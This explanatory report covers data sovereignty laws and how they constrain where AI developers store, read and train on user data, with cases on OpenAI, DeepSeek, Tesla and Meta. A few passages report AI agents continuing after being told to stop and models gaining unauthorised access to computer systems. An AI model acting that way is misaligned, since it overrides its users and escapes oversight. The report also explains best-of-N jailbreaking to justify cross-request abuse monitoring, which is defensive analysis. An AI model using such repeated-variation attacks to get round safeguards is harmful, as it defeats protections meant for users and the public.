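# Data sovereignty rules and their effect on training and monitoring globally deployed AI

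## What are data sovereignty rules, and what does an AI developer need to observe?

Data sovereignty is the claim of a state or community to govern data about its people or produced in its territory. States act on this claim through laws on where companies may store the data, who may read it and whether it may leave the country. The Belfer Center's *Sovereignty and Data Localization* traces these laws mainly to fear that foreign governments will access the data, and partly to a wish to hold back foreign competitors. The laws affect AI developers, who train models on data from many countries and rely on usage records to detect abuse and failures after deployment.

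The word "sovereignty" is often used for narrower concepts. Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. Data residency is a provider's contractual promise to keep a customer's data in a chosen region, which a customer may want even where no law requires it. Retention is how long a provider keeps the data, wherever they are stored. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that localization does not stop a foreign company from reading and managing the data it stores locally. The paper reserves "data sovereignty" for full control, including control of the technology that stores and processes the data. Hardly any state would meet that definition, so the term here means a state's claim to such control, whether or not the state can enforce it.

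Under the related principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, peoples such as Māori in New Zealand and First Nations in Canada assert a right to govern data about their members, lands and knowledge. This can conflict with a state's own claim, since a government that stores all its data domestically may still hold an Indigenous people's records without their consent.

### One request from Germany

Suppose a woman in Leipzig pastes a letter from her doctor into ChatGPT, a chatbot run by the US company OpenAI, and asks what the letter means. She uses a personal account.

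The prompt is the text she sends, which here includes her diagnosis. Her browser also sends data that OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, as updated in August 2026, lists as the IP address, the time of the request, the device and its identifiers, and the country. Her account already holds her name and date of birth. OpenAI needs the text to answer her. If she is on the Free or Go plan and has consented, its advertising system also uses her past chats to choose the ads she sees. Formally, she deals with OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin, which is legally responsible for her data, but the servers are outside the European Economic Area, in the United States and other places. Sending her letter was therefore a cross-border transfer, a term that covers sending data to another country and, under many laws, letting someone there read it.

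Inference runs the model on the prompt to produce the answer she wants. That answer restates her diagnosis in plain German, so it is as sensitive as the letter. In an ordinary deployment, the machine has to hold the text unencrypted while it computes, even if the text is well encrypted before and after.

A real-time classifier, a program that scores text for signs of forbidden use, checks the exchange as it happens. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI describes two stages. Small, fast classifiers first flag content related to the subject. They are tuned to miss little, even if that means more false alarms. A reasoning model then reviews the flagged content against the company's policies. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. This step creates new data, in the form of scores and labels, that the company's safety staff want.

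A deployed AI system produces telemetry, meaning records of its use such as prompts, outputs, classifier scores and account data. OpenAI keeps a user's chat in her history until she deletes it, then removes it within 30 days unless the company has security or legal grounds for keeping it. For companies that build on its models through its programming interface (API), OpenAI by default keeps separate logs for abuse monitoring, meaning automated and human checks of telemetry for forbidden uses. Those logs can hold prompts, outputs and classifier results, normally for up to 30 days. Safety staff want access to the stored records, and sometimes the police or the other side in a lawsuit do too.

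A person may then read the chat. OpenAI lets authorised staff or contractors do so for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that a review of content flagged by an automated system can lead to a warning or the loss of the account. Human review adds a decision about the user and a record of who opened the chat. It can also involve a data transfer. If a reviewer in San Francisco read a log stored in Frankfurt, many laws would count this as sending the data abroad.

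If the training setting is on in her account, the people who build OpenAI's models can also use her messages and the model's answers to improve later models. Once OpenAI has removed identifiers from the chat and unlinked it from her account, deleting the chat no longer removes OpenAI's copy. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content.

### Four questions about the same data

People arguing about a request like this one tend to conflate where the data are stored, how long the provider keeps them, who holds the encryption keys, and which government can compel disclosure. Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open.

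Localization laws and residency contracts govern where data are located. OpenAI offers European residency to business and university customers and to API users, so the woman in Leipzig does not qualify. Even for customers who do, a provider may store content in one region and run the model in another.

How long the provider keeps the data can change even if the data stay where they are. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer chats and API content, including chats that users had deleted and that OpenAI would otherwise have erased within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), written by OpenAI's chief operating officer, gives the company's side of the dispute. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI later noted that it no longer had to keep European conversations,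 which implies that the order had covered them, so a chat deleted in Leipzig that summer would have been kept because of a US lawsuit. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because under that arrangement the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request and so had nothing to preserve.

Customer-managed keys are encryption keys that the customer holds, and nobody can read the stored data without them. A provider could therefore keep the data for years, in any country, and see only scrambled text. The keys protect stored logs, but in an ordinary deployment they do not protect prompts during inference.

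Which government can compel disclosure depends mostly on who controls the data, according to a 2025 opinion that legal scholars at the University of Cologne wrote for the German Interior Ministry. The scholars found that US authorities can demand data from servers in Germany, even servers run by a German subsidiary, if the US parent can get the subsidiary to hand the data over. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018) covers whatever is in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. Storing data in the United States still adds exposure because, according to the scholars, US intelligence law reaches data there wherever the company is based.

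Microsoft's position in France shows that a system can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. The company stores its French customers' data in data centres in the European Union, which meets the demand about location. But in June 2025 Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, told the French Senate that he could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, according to PPC Land and heise online's *Not sovereign*.

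Using a European provider does not fully protect data from foreign demands either, and those demands can come from countries other than the United States. heise online's *Canadian Court* describes an Ontario judge ordering the French company OVHcloud to hand over data stored in European data centres, reasoning that a company offering services in Canada counts as present there.

Who holds the encryption keys can affect whether a government can compel a provider to disclose data. According to the University of Cologne scholars, a provider that stores only encrypted data and leaves the keys with others would probably fall outside the duty to disclose. But US procedural law also requires companies to preserve material they can expect a court to demand, and a provider that makes itself unable to comply risks fines or criminal penalties. Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give the mere possibility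 of a US demand. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* cites an analysis by Stefan Hessel and two colleagues, who hold that the abstract risk does not by itself make a US provider unreliable under European data protection law, as long as nobody has shown systematic violations. That seems a fair reading of what a customer may lawfully do, but US authorities can still order the provider to disclose data.

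### What developers use telemetry for

Developers use telemetry to improve models, catch misuse and find malfunctions. These purposes require rather different data, but one stored chat can serve all three, which is perhaps why public debate so often treats "keeping the logs" as a single act.

To improve a model, a developer needs examples of what people ask and where the answers fall short. A sample is enough, and the developer does not need to know who wrote it, so users can refuse to have their chats used without preventing this work. A provider can also separate training from other uses of chats. OpenAI, for example, does not train on ChatGPT's temporary chats while they remain temporary, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

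Monitoring a sample of users works badly for catching misuse, and monitoring only volunteers works even worse, because someone planning a fraud would opt out. The developer also has to know that two suspicious requests came from the same account or device, and needs an account to close. OpenAI therefore uses IP addresses and device identifiers to detect abuse, although this data would add little to a training set.

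When a model malfunctions, the user has usually done nothing wrong, so searching the prompt for bad intent won't reveal the problem, which lies in what the model did. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, mentions agents "autonomously engaging in destructive behavior" and refers to three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. From here on, "incident" means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether by misuse or by malfunction. To reconstruct one, an investigator needs the instructions the system received and the sequence of actions that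 followed.

Developers can detect some malfunctions from statistics alone, without reading any prompts. A server failure, for example, appears as a drop in completed requests. But if the model misread the doctor's letter and told the woman in Leipzig that a serious finding was harmless, the classifier scores would be low and the answer would be fluent. Only a person or automated system that compared the letter with the answer could tell that anything had gone wrong.

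### Checking one request and checking many

A single-request check examines one prompt and its output. It can finish before the user receives the answer, and the provider can discard everything afterwards, so it is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR). Cross-request checks compare many requests over days or across accounts, so they need records of earlier requests.

Best-of-N jailbreaking shows why the difference between checking single requests and checking a whole series matters. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. In the best-of-N version, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations in the hope that one will work. If each variation succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A safeguard that stops 99.5%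 of attempts therefore has about a 92% chance of failing at least once in 500 attempts. Improving the single-request check helps, but the attacker can respond by sending more variations. Anyone looking at the whole series can easily recognize the misuse, because one account has submitted 500 variations of the same forbidden request.

Other kinds of misuse are harder to detect from a single request. Someone using stolen credentials may request only what the account is allowed to request, and the provider cannot tell that this behaviour is unusual without a record of how the account's owner normally behaves. Anthropic adds espionage and data extortion campaigns, whose individual steps may look like routine technical work. OpenAI argues that looking at activity over a longer period also helps to distinguish legitimate use from misuse. This would presumably help a security researcher whose questions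 look alarming one at a time.

These are arguments from companies about their own products, and neither company reports how many attacks cross-request checks caught that single-request checks missed, so the size of the benefit remains unclear. Some benefit seems hard to deny, because the arithmetic of repeated attempts holds regardless of the companies' interests. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that had ZDR. But it says many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on those terms.

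A cross-request check thus has requirements that a single-request check mostly does not. Someone has to keep the records long enough to compare them, and the system that compares them has to be able to access and read them wherever they are stored.

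## Which laws restrict the movement of AI data across borders?

Laws that restrict the export of data work in one of three ways. A storage mandate requires a company to keep certain data, or at least the first copy, inside the country. A conditional transfer rule lets data leave once the sender meets a condition, such as signing an approved contract or passing a government review. A ban on named countries blocks only exports to a few countries whose governments the state distrusts. Some countries combine these, as China does with a storage mandate for its most sensitive operators and a conditional rule for nearly everybody else.

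Legislators wrote most of these laws with customer databases in mind, and the laws have no separate category for prompts or classifier scores. How they treat a record usually depends on whether it is personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A chat log tied to an account is nearly always personal data.

### Storage mandates

Russia has the clearest restriction. Since September 2015, anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data has had to record, store and update it in databases in Russia. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 reworded this duty as a ban on using foreign databases when collecting the data. A company may still send a copy abroad afterwards if it first notifies the regulator, Roskomnadzor, which can forbid the transfer. Breaking the storage rule can cost a company 6 million roubles, or 18 million for a repeat offence. These fines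 are small for a large developer, so blocking is the more serious penalty. Roskomnadzor blocked LinkedIn in 2016.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and telecoms networks, to store personal information and "important data" gathered in China inside the country. They may export this data only after an official security assessment. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extended the storage requirement to other companies that handle personal information above a volume set by the regulator.

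Under a 2022 decree, Vietnamese companies must store their users' data in Vietnam. A foreign online service must do so only if the authorities find that people used it to break the cybersecurity law and the company then failed to cooperate. It must then keep the data there for at least 24 months. The decree implements a 2018 law that a new Cybersecurity Law replaced in July 2026, so the details may change. Such a mandate makes companies keep data longer as well as locally, which would help investigators inside the country but do little for a safety team outside it.

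### Conditional transfer rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA) only if the data remain protected after they arrive. It does not require companies to store data in Europe. Under Chapter V, the simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the sender needs one of the safeguards listed in Article 46. Most companies choose standard contractual clauses, a Commission template under which the foreign recipient promises to meet European standards. Without either an adequacy decision or a safeguard, a company can transfer data only under narrow exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Violating these rules can lead to a fine of up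 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A contract with a data recipient does not bind the recipient's government. In Schrems II, a 2020 case about Facebook started by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, the EU Court of Justice upheld the standard clauses but held that a company using them must first check whether the destination country's law lets the recipient keep its promises. If it does not, the company must add protection or stop sending the data. Encryption with keys held in Europe can protect a backup, but it is much less useful for monitoring. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that it could envisage no effective technical measure where the recipient needs the data unencrypted and its government's powers of access go too far.

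The legal basis for transferring data from the EU to the United States has been unstable. The Court of Justice struck down two EU-US arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The third arrangement, the 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework, is an adequacy decision that covers only US companies that publicly commit to its privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces their commitments, and a new Data Protection Review Court hears Europeans' complaints about US intelligence agencies. The Framework had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*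 (2026).

Two disputes threaten the Framework. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the review court lacks independence and that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed on 31 October 2025, and the Court of Justice had still not ruled a year later. The other dispute began with *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The Framework refers explicitly to the FTC's independence, so the EDPB asked the Commission in July 2026 to review the Framework. The privacy group noyb, of which Schrems is honorary chair, responded to the ruling with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. EU and US officials disagree with noyb. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission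 told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the Framework and leaves the other transfer tools untouched, Duball reports.

Klingvall seems right about how *Slaughter* affects the clauses, but her point would not help much if Latombe won. His argument is about government access, which a company relying on standard clauses must also assess. In 2023, for example, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard clauses after Privacy Shield was invalidated.

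China's conditional rule relies on thresholds. The Personal Information Protection Law offers an exporter three routes: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, a standard contract filed with the authorities, or certification. Provisions from March 2024 determine which route applies, counting the people whose data a company has exported since 1 January of the current year:

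- For ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people, the company needs none of the three.
- For ordinary information about 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information about fewer than 10,000, it needs the contract or certification.
- Above either upper limit, it must pass the security assessment.

Critical infrastructure operators need to pass China's security assessment however little data they export. So does anyone exporting important data, which under the Data Security Law of 2021 means, roughly, data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Sensitive information includes health, finances and a person's movements. Because people tell chatbots about illnesses and debts, an exporter of chat logs would presumably reach the 10,000-person limit for sensitive information long before the 1 million-person limit for other personal information. The maximum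 fine is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The 2024 provisions help Chinese developers with customers abroad by exempting foreigners' data that a company brings into China, processes and sends out again without adding Chinese data.

Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires exporters to document their transfers rather than get permission for them. Exporters must file an impact assessment with the authorities within 60 days of the first transfer, and the authorities can later halt the transfers. The law also counts using a platform abroad to process data collected in Vietnam as a cross-border transfer, which closely fits the use of an ordinary chatbot hosted in another country. Fines for breaking the transfer rules can reach 5% of the previous year's revenue.

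### Bans on named countries

The United States has no general law against exporting personal data. But a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts access by "countries of concern", which were China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela when the rule was issued. It also covers companies that those countries or their residents own by half or more, and people who live or work there. The rule applies once the data pass a size threshold within twelve months: more than 10,000 US persons for health or financial data, 1,000 devices for precise location, 100 people for human genomes, and 100,000 people for linked identifiers such as names with device numbers.

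Above those thresholds, the rule prohibits selling or licensing the data to a covered party. It allows employment, investment and supplier agreements with such a party only if they meet federal security requirements. Those requirements would apply to an AI developer that hired a contractor in China to review flagged American chats about health, once the volume was large enough. In one of the rule's examples, a company knowingly licenses to a covered party a chatbot that can reproduce the American health data it was trained on. The Justice Department treats that licence as a prohibited data sale, so licensing a model can count as exporting the data it has memorised. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

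Unlike the GDPR, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data anywhere by default, unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. Rules issued in November 2025 also let the government set conditions on making exported data available to a foreign state. In addition, the government can order large companies that it designates as "significant data fiduciaries" to keep in India any data the government specifies, along with traffic data about its flow. The rules' main duties take effect in May 2027, so an AI company planning for India has to allow for restrictions whose content it does not yet know.

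| Law | Mechanism | Test for export | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Chapter V | Conditional | Adequacy decision, or a safeguard plus a check of foreign law | €20 million or 4% of world turnover, whichever is higher | In force since 2018; appeal over the US framework pending |
| China: Cybersecurity, Data Security and Personal Information Protection laws | Storage mandate and conditional | Official assessment above 1 million people, or from 10,000 for sensitive data | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | In force; current thresholds date from March 2024 |
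| Russia: personal data law | Storage mandate | First copy in Russia, then notice to the regulator | 18 million roubles for a repeat storage offence; blocking | In force since 2015; tightened July 2025 |
| Vietnam: data protection and cybersecurity laws | Conditional, with a storage mandate | Impact assessment within 60 days of first transfer | 5% of the previous year's revenue | Data protection law in force since January 2026 |
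| India: data protection act and rules | Power to ban transfers to named countries and to require storage | Free unless the government restricts it | 500 million rupees, or 1.5 billion for breaching the special duties of designated companies | Main duties due May 2027 |
| US: Justice Department bulk data rule | Ban on named countries | Size thresholds by type of data | 20 years in prison; civil fines of up to twice the deal's value or a fixed sum, whichever is higher | In force since April 2025 |

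### Remote reading by foreign staff

If a developer stores European logs in Frankfurt but lets its safety team in California read them on screen, that counts as a transfer under EU law when the team works for a different company from the one that holds the logs.

The GDPR does not define "transfer", so regulators set out a three-part test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The sender must be subject to the GDPR for the processing in question. It must disclose the data or make them available to another controller (an organisation that decides why and how to use data) or processor (one that handles data on a controller's behalf). The recipient must be outside the EEA. Displaying data on a screen abroad for troubleshooting is enough. The EDPB also lists granting access rights to an account as an example of making data available. On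 that reading, an on-call engineer's standing permission to open logs from abroad needs a legal basis even when nobody uses it.

Under the GDPR, a transfer requires two separate organisations, which has odd results. When the woman in Leipzig pastes in her doctor's letter, she makes no transfer, because a private person disclosing her own data is not an exporter. The transfer happens when OpenAI Ireland makes the letter available to a separate company that runs the servers in the United States. If she had used an American service with no European subsidiary, sending the letter would not have been a transfer, although the rest of the GDPR would still apply to the service. JD Supra's *The Interplay Between GDPR's Article 3* adds that an employee who logs in while travelling makes no transfer, but disclosure between two companies in the same group may be one.

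TikTok, the video platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, stored European users' data outside China, but staff in China could open it remotely. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) decided that this remote access was a data transfer that broke the GDPR. It imposed fines of €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers and the rest for failing to inform users properly. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), called it the first transfer enforcement to concern remote access rather than storage.

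Ireland's High Court upheld the findings of infringement against TikTok in June 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data are safe abroad. The court held that the company must be able to demonstrate that they are, and that a gap in its assessment is enough for a breach, even if the regulator has not studied Chinese law itself. However, the court sent the corrective orders back for reconsideration because the regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions and had not explained why TikTok's pseudonymisation and other privacy measures did not justify a milder remedy. The court addressed the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June.

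China and the United States treat reading data remotely in much the same way. Under the Chinese regulator's filing guide, data counts as exported when people abroad can query or download it from a server in China. The US Justice Department defines access to include the ability to read or view data.

US staff may lawfully read European logs remotely while their company belongs to the Data Privacy Framework and meets the GDPR's other duties. Even if the logs are stored in Europe, the company still needs the Framework or a substitute for it.

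### Pseudonymised logs

Developers can replace names and account numbers in logs with codes and keep the key elsewhere. If the coded logs were no longer personal data, the GDPR's transfer rules would not apply to them.

In the leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of them in coded form to the auditors Deloitte. Some of those people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, that they had not been told. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), coded data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because coding may prevent an outsider from identifying anyone.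 But the duty to disclose who will receive the data depends on whether the collector can identify the people concerned at the time of collection, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. The court added that a person's opinions are by nature closely linked to that person, which is presumably true of many prompts too.

This ruling would help an overseas safety team less if the team acts on another company's instructions than if it sets its own purposes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, requires a processor to judge whether data is personal from the perspective of the controller it works for. If OpenAI Ireland can link a coded log to an account, the log is also personal data for a US affiliate that analyses it on the Irish company's instructions, even if the affiliate never sees the key. The draft expressly lists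 the GDPR's transfer articles among those that bind such a processor. For an independent recipient, the test is whether the recipient itself could identify anyone from the data. The draft gives the example of a research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital and uses them for its own purposes.

Free text is hard to anonymise. A prompt may contain a name, an employer and a rare diagnosis, all of which remain after the account number is removed. A contract forbidding the recipient to re-identify people is not enough on its own, because the EDPB's draft guidelines treat contractual limits as a supplement to technical measures, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

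The main difficulty in anonymizing abuse-monitoring logs is their purpose. Under the draft, people are identifiable if someone can realistically distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which is what abuse monitoring is meant to do. If a log lets an analyst tell that account 7431 sent 500 variants of a forbidden request and should lose access, it singles out the user even if nobody learns the user's name. Daily counts of refusals could be anonymous, but a log detailed enough to act on probably could not.

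In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected that change in the Council's negotiating position of October 2026 and proposed wording on pseudonymisation instead. The Brussels Times notes in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. For now the existing definition still applies, and developers have to work with *SRB* and a draft whose consultation closed on 30 October.

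Coding the data helps even less under the US bulk data rule, which applies to data above its thresholds whether or not the company has anonymised or encrypted them.

### Compelled access and the CLOUD Act

Transfer rules govern the data a company chooses to send abroad, but they do not stop a foreign court from ordering it to hand data over. In the United States, the main statute on such orders is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. It grew out of a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept in Dublin. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering the case. Under the act, a provider that receives such an order must hand over the requested data if it controls them, wherever they are stored.

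The US CLOUD Act is narrower than some European marketing suggests. It created no power to collect data in bulk, and investigators generally still need a judge's warrant to get the content of messages. It also lets a provider challenge an order, but only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to bring such agreements into force, and the EU opened negotiations in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider challenging an order for a German customer's logs has to rely on the court's general willingness to respect foreign law.

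A provider that receives a US order for logs stored abroad may face conflicting legal duties. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable only if an international agreement supports it, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Storing the logs in a German data centre does not resolve the conflict, because the US order still covers any log that a US parent company can obtain from its subsidiary. Zero data retention or customer-managed encryption keys may leave the provider with nothing readable to hand over, but they also limit what it can check for abuse.

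### The DeepSeek cases

A case in January 2025 concerned AI prompts themselves. After a chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular worldwide that month, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

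DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February while the country's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated. In April the commission reported that the company had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user interface. The commission found the transfer of prompts unnecessary and told DeepSeek to delete those already sent. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending them, and the app returned to Korean app stores at the end of April.

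In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, declared DeepSeek's transfers to China unlawful because the company had not shown that German users' data was protected there to a standard equivalent to the EU's. DeepSeek passed the data to Chinese processors, which counts as a transfer under the EDPB's test, although a Chinese company's direct collection of data from users does not. After DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw the app or meet the conditions for lawful transfers, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Her report obliged the two companies to consider removing it from their German stores.

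Korea's commission got DeepSeek to change its data flows because the company cooperated. The Italian and German authorities faced a company with no European office, and Kamp had to turn to the app stores. All three cases concerned DeepSeek's own service. Anyone can also download its models and run them on a computer in Berlin or Seoul. Prompts then need not go to China, and DeepSeek receives no telemetry.

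## How do these laws change what models are trained on?

Most of the training data for language models is public web text, and data sovereignty laws do little to stop that text from crossing borders. A crawler (a program that copies web pages) in Virginia can fetch a German newspaper article as easily as a reader in Leipzig can, and no company in Germany has to export it. The laws matter much more for records of what people do, such as chats, viewing histories and video from cars, because a company collects these in one country and then needs permission to move them.

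In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of web pages, books and code, so this stage depends little on data these laws restrict. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give useful answers, depends on such data somewhat more. Developers pay people to write and rank answers, and they set the model tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems. Unlike these sources, real chats show what users ask when nobody is paying them. A developer that cannot export its Vietnamese users' chats can still hire Vietnamese speakers to write prompts, but this costs more and the prompts are probably less varied.

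Other kinds of AI have no large public source of training data to use instead. A driving system learns from camera footage, and a recommendation system learns from what millions of people watched or skipped.

### Tesla's driving data in China

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Its neural network learned to drive from video that customers' cars recorded, mostly in the United States. Tesla promised in May 2021 to store all data from cars sold in mainland China inside the country, and completed its Shanghai data centre that October, according to *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026). Tesla's staff in China then spent years seeking approval to export the data, TimesLIVE (2024) reported.

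In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that China would not let the company export training video and that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China". *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Tesla instead trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. If Musk described both restrictions correctly, Tesla could have complied with Chinese law by training in Shanghai, but US policy prevented it.

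Tesla released a limited city-driving version in China on 25 February 2025. The blogger Chen Zhen received seven fines in one test drive, according to Automotive World, for offences including driving in bicycle lanes and crossing solid lines. Electrek's *Tesla drivers are racking up fines using FSD in China* linked such errors to the limits on training data. Tesla soon suspended the rollout while it waited for regulatory approval. For most of the next two years, Chinese owners who had paid about $8,000 for the package could use it only on highways.

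In February 2026 a Tesla vice president, Grace Tao, confirmed that the company had opened an AI training centre in China, but she did not disclose its computing capacity. Electrek's *Tesla now has AI training capability in China* points out that Tesla could now train on video from its Chinese cars without exporting it. In August a Tesla insider denied rumours that the company had emptied its Shanghai data centre, and TechNode added that Tesla was working with Baidu on maps that comply with Chinese law.

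The city-driving features returned on 4 December 2026, for cars with Tesla's newer hardware. 快科技's *多名博主实测特斯拉FSD V14* (2026) collects the first tests by bloggers. The bloggers found that the car drove remarkably smoothly, and one said it now handled very complex junctions almost without error. Another compared it to an experienced foreign driver who has not yet learned the local rules. In the tests, the car still strayed into bicycle lanes, stopped at red lights where Chinese rules allow a right turn, and ignored the marked areas where cars wait to turn left.

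ifanr's *64000 元的 FSD V14 入华实况* (2026) infers from such errors that Tesla had done little training for Chinese roads. That is plausible, but the evidence is a few days of driving by bloggers and car owners, and ifanr itself reports similar faults in South Korea, where China's export rules do not apply. In tests by Korea's expressway operator, FSD's aggressive mode crossed solid white lines to get into a bus lane. ifanr also attributes several low-speed scrapes in China to Tesla's reliance on cameras, which judge the distance to low obstacles poorly, and more Chinese video might not cure that.

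The export restriction forced Tesla to use worse training data in 2025. The harm to the product is harder to judge, because the wait for software approval also kept city driving off the market, and because the errors remained ten months after the training centre opened. Either Tesla had not yet made much use of its Chinese video, or the video did not fix them.

### Meta's use of European posts

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, including training a model, wherever the computers are. One such basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which applies if the company has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and can show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. People often blame transfer rules for obstacles that come from this separate requirement. One way to tell the two kinds of rule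 apart is to ask whether a local data centre would solve the problem. It would have solved Tesla's, if the United States had allowed it, but would not have helped Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

In 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public posts unless they objected. It cited "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, but the privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries, arguing that Meta needed consent. Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission. It said that without local information it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience", and it delayed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI.

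The Irish commission asked the EDPB for guidance. In December 2024 the board answered that legitimate interests can justify training a model, but that regulators must judge each case on its facts. In April 2025 Meta announced a revised plan to train on adults' public posts and comments and on what people typed to Meta AI, but not on private messages with friends and family.

On 21 May 2025 the Irish commission said that Meta had responded to its concerns with clearer notices, an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details. It did not block the training, but it required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards worked. Two days later the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an urgent injunction. The court accepted that training AI was a legitimate aim and saw no less intrusive method that would work equally well.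 In weighing the users' interests, it considered that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private.

The consumer association had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent. The judges held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not count as combining data in this sense, because Meta was not linking any particular user's records. Their assessment was preliminary, as is usual in urgent proceedings. Meta began training on 27 May.

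Meta never had to keep the posts in Europe. The dispute delayed its use of them by eleven months and led it to exclude the posts of people who objected. The effect on the quality of the models is unknown, since Meta does not appear to have published a comparison of models trained with and without European posts. The warning about a second-rate experience now looks somewhat overstated, because Meta launched its assistant in Europe in March 2025, two months before training on the posts began, using a model that it said was not trained on EU users' data.

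### TikTok's retrained recommendations

A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. The resulting settlement changed the ownership and also restricts where the data stay and what the algorithm learns from. ByteDance completed the deal in January 2026, moving the business into a new joint venture. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to a memo described by Fortune (2025).

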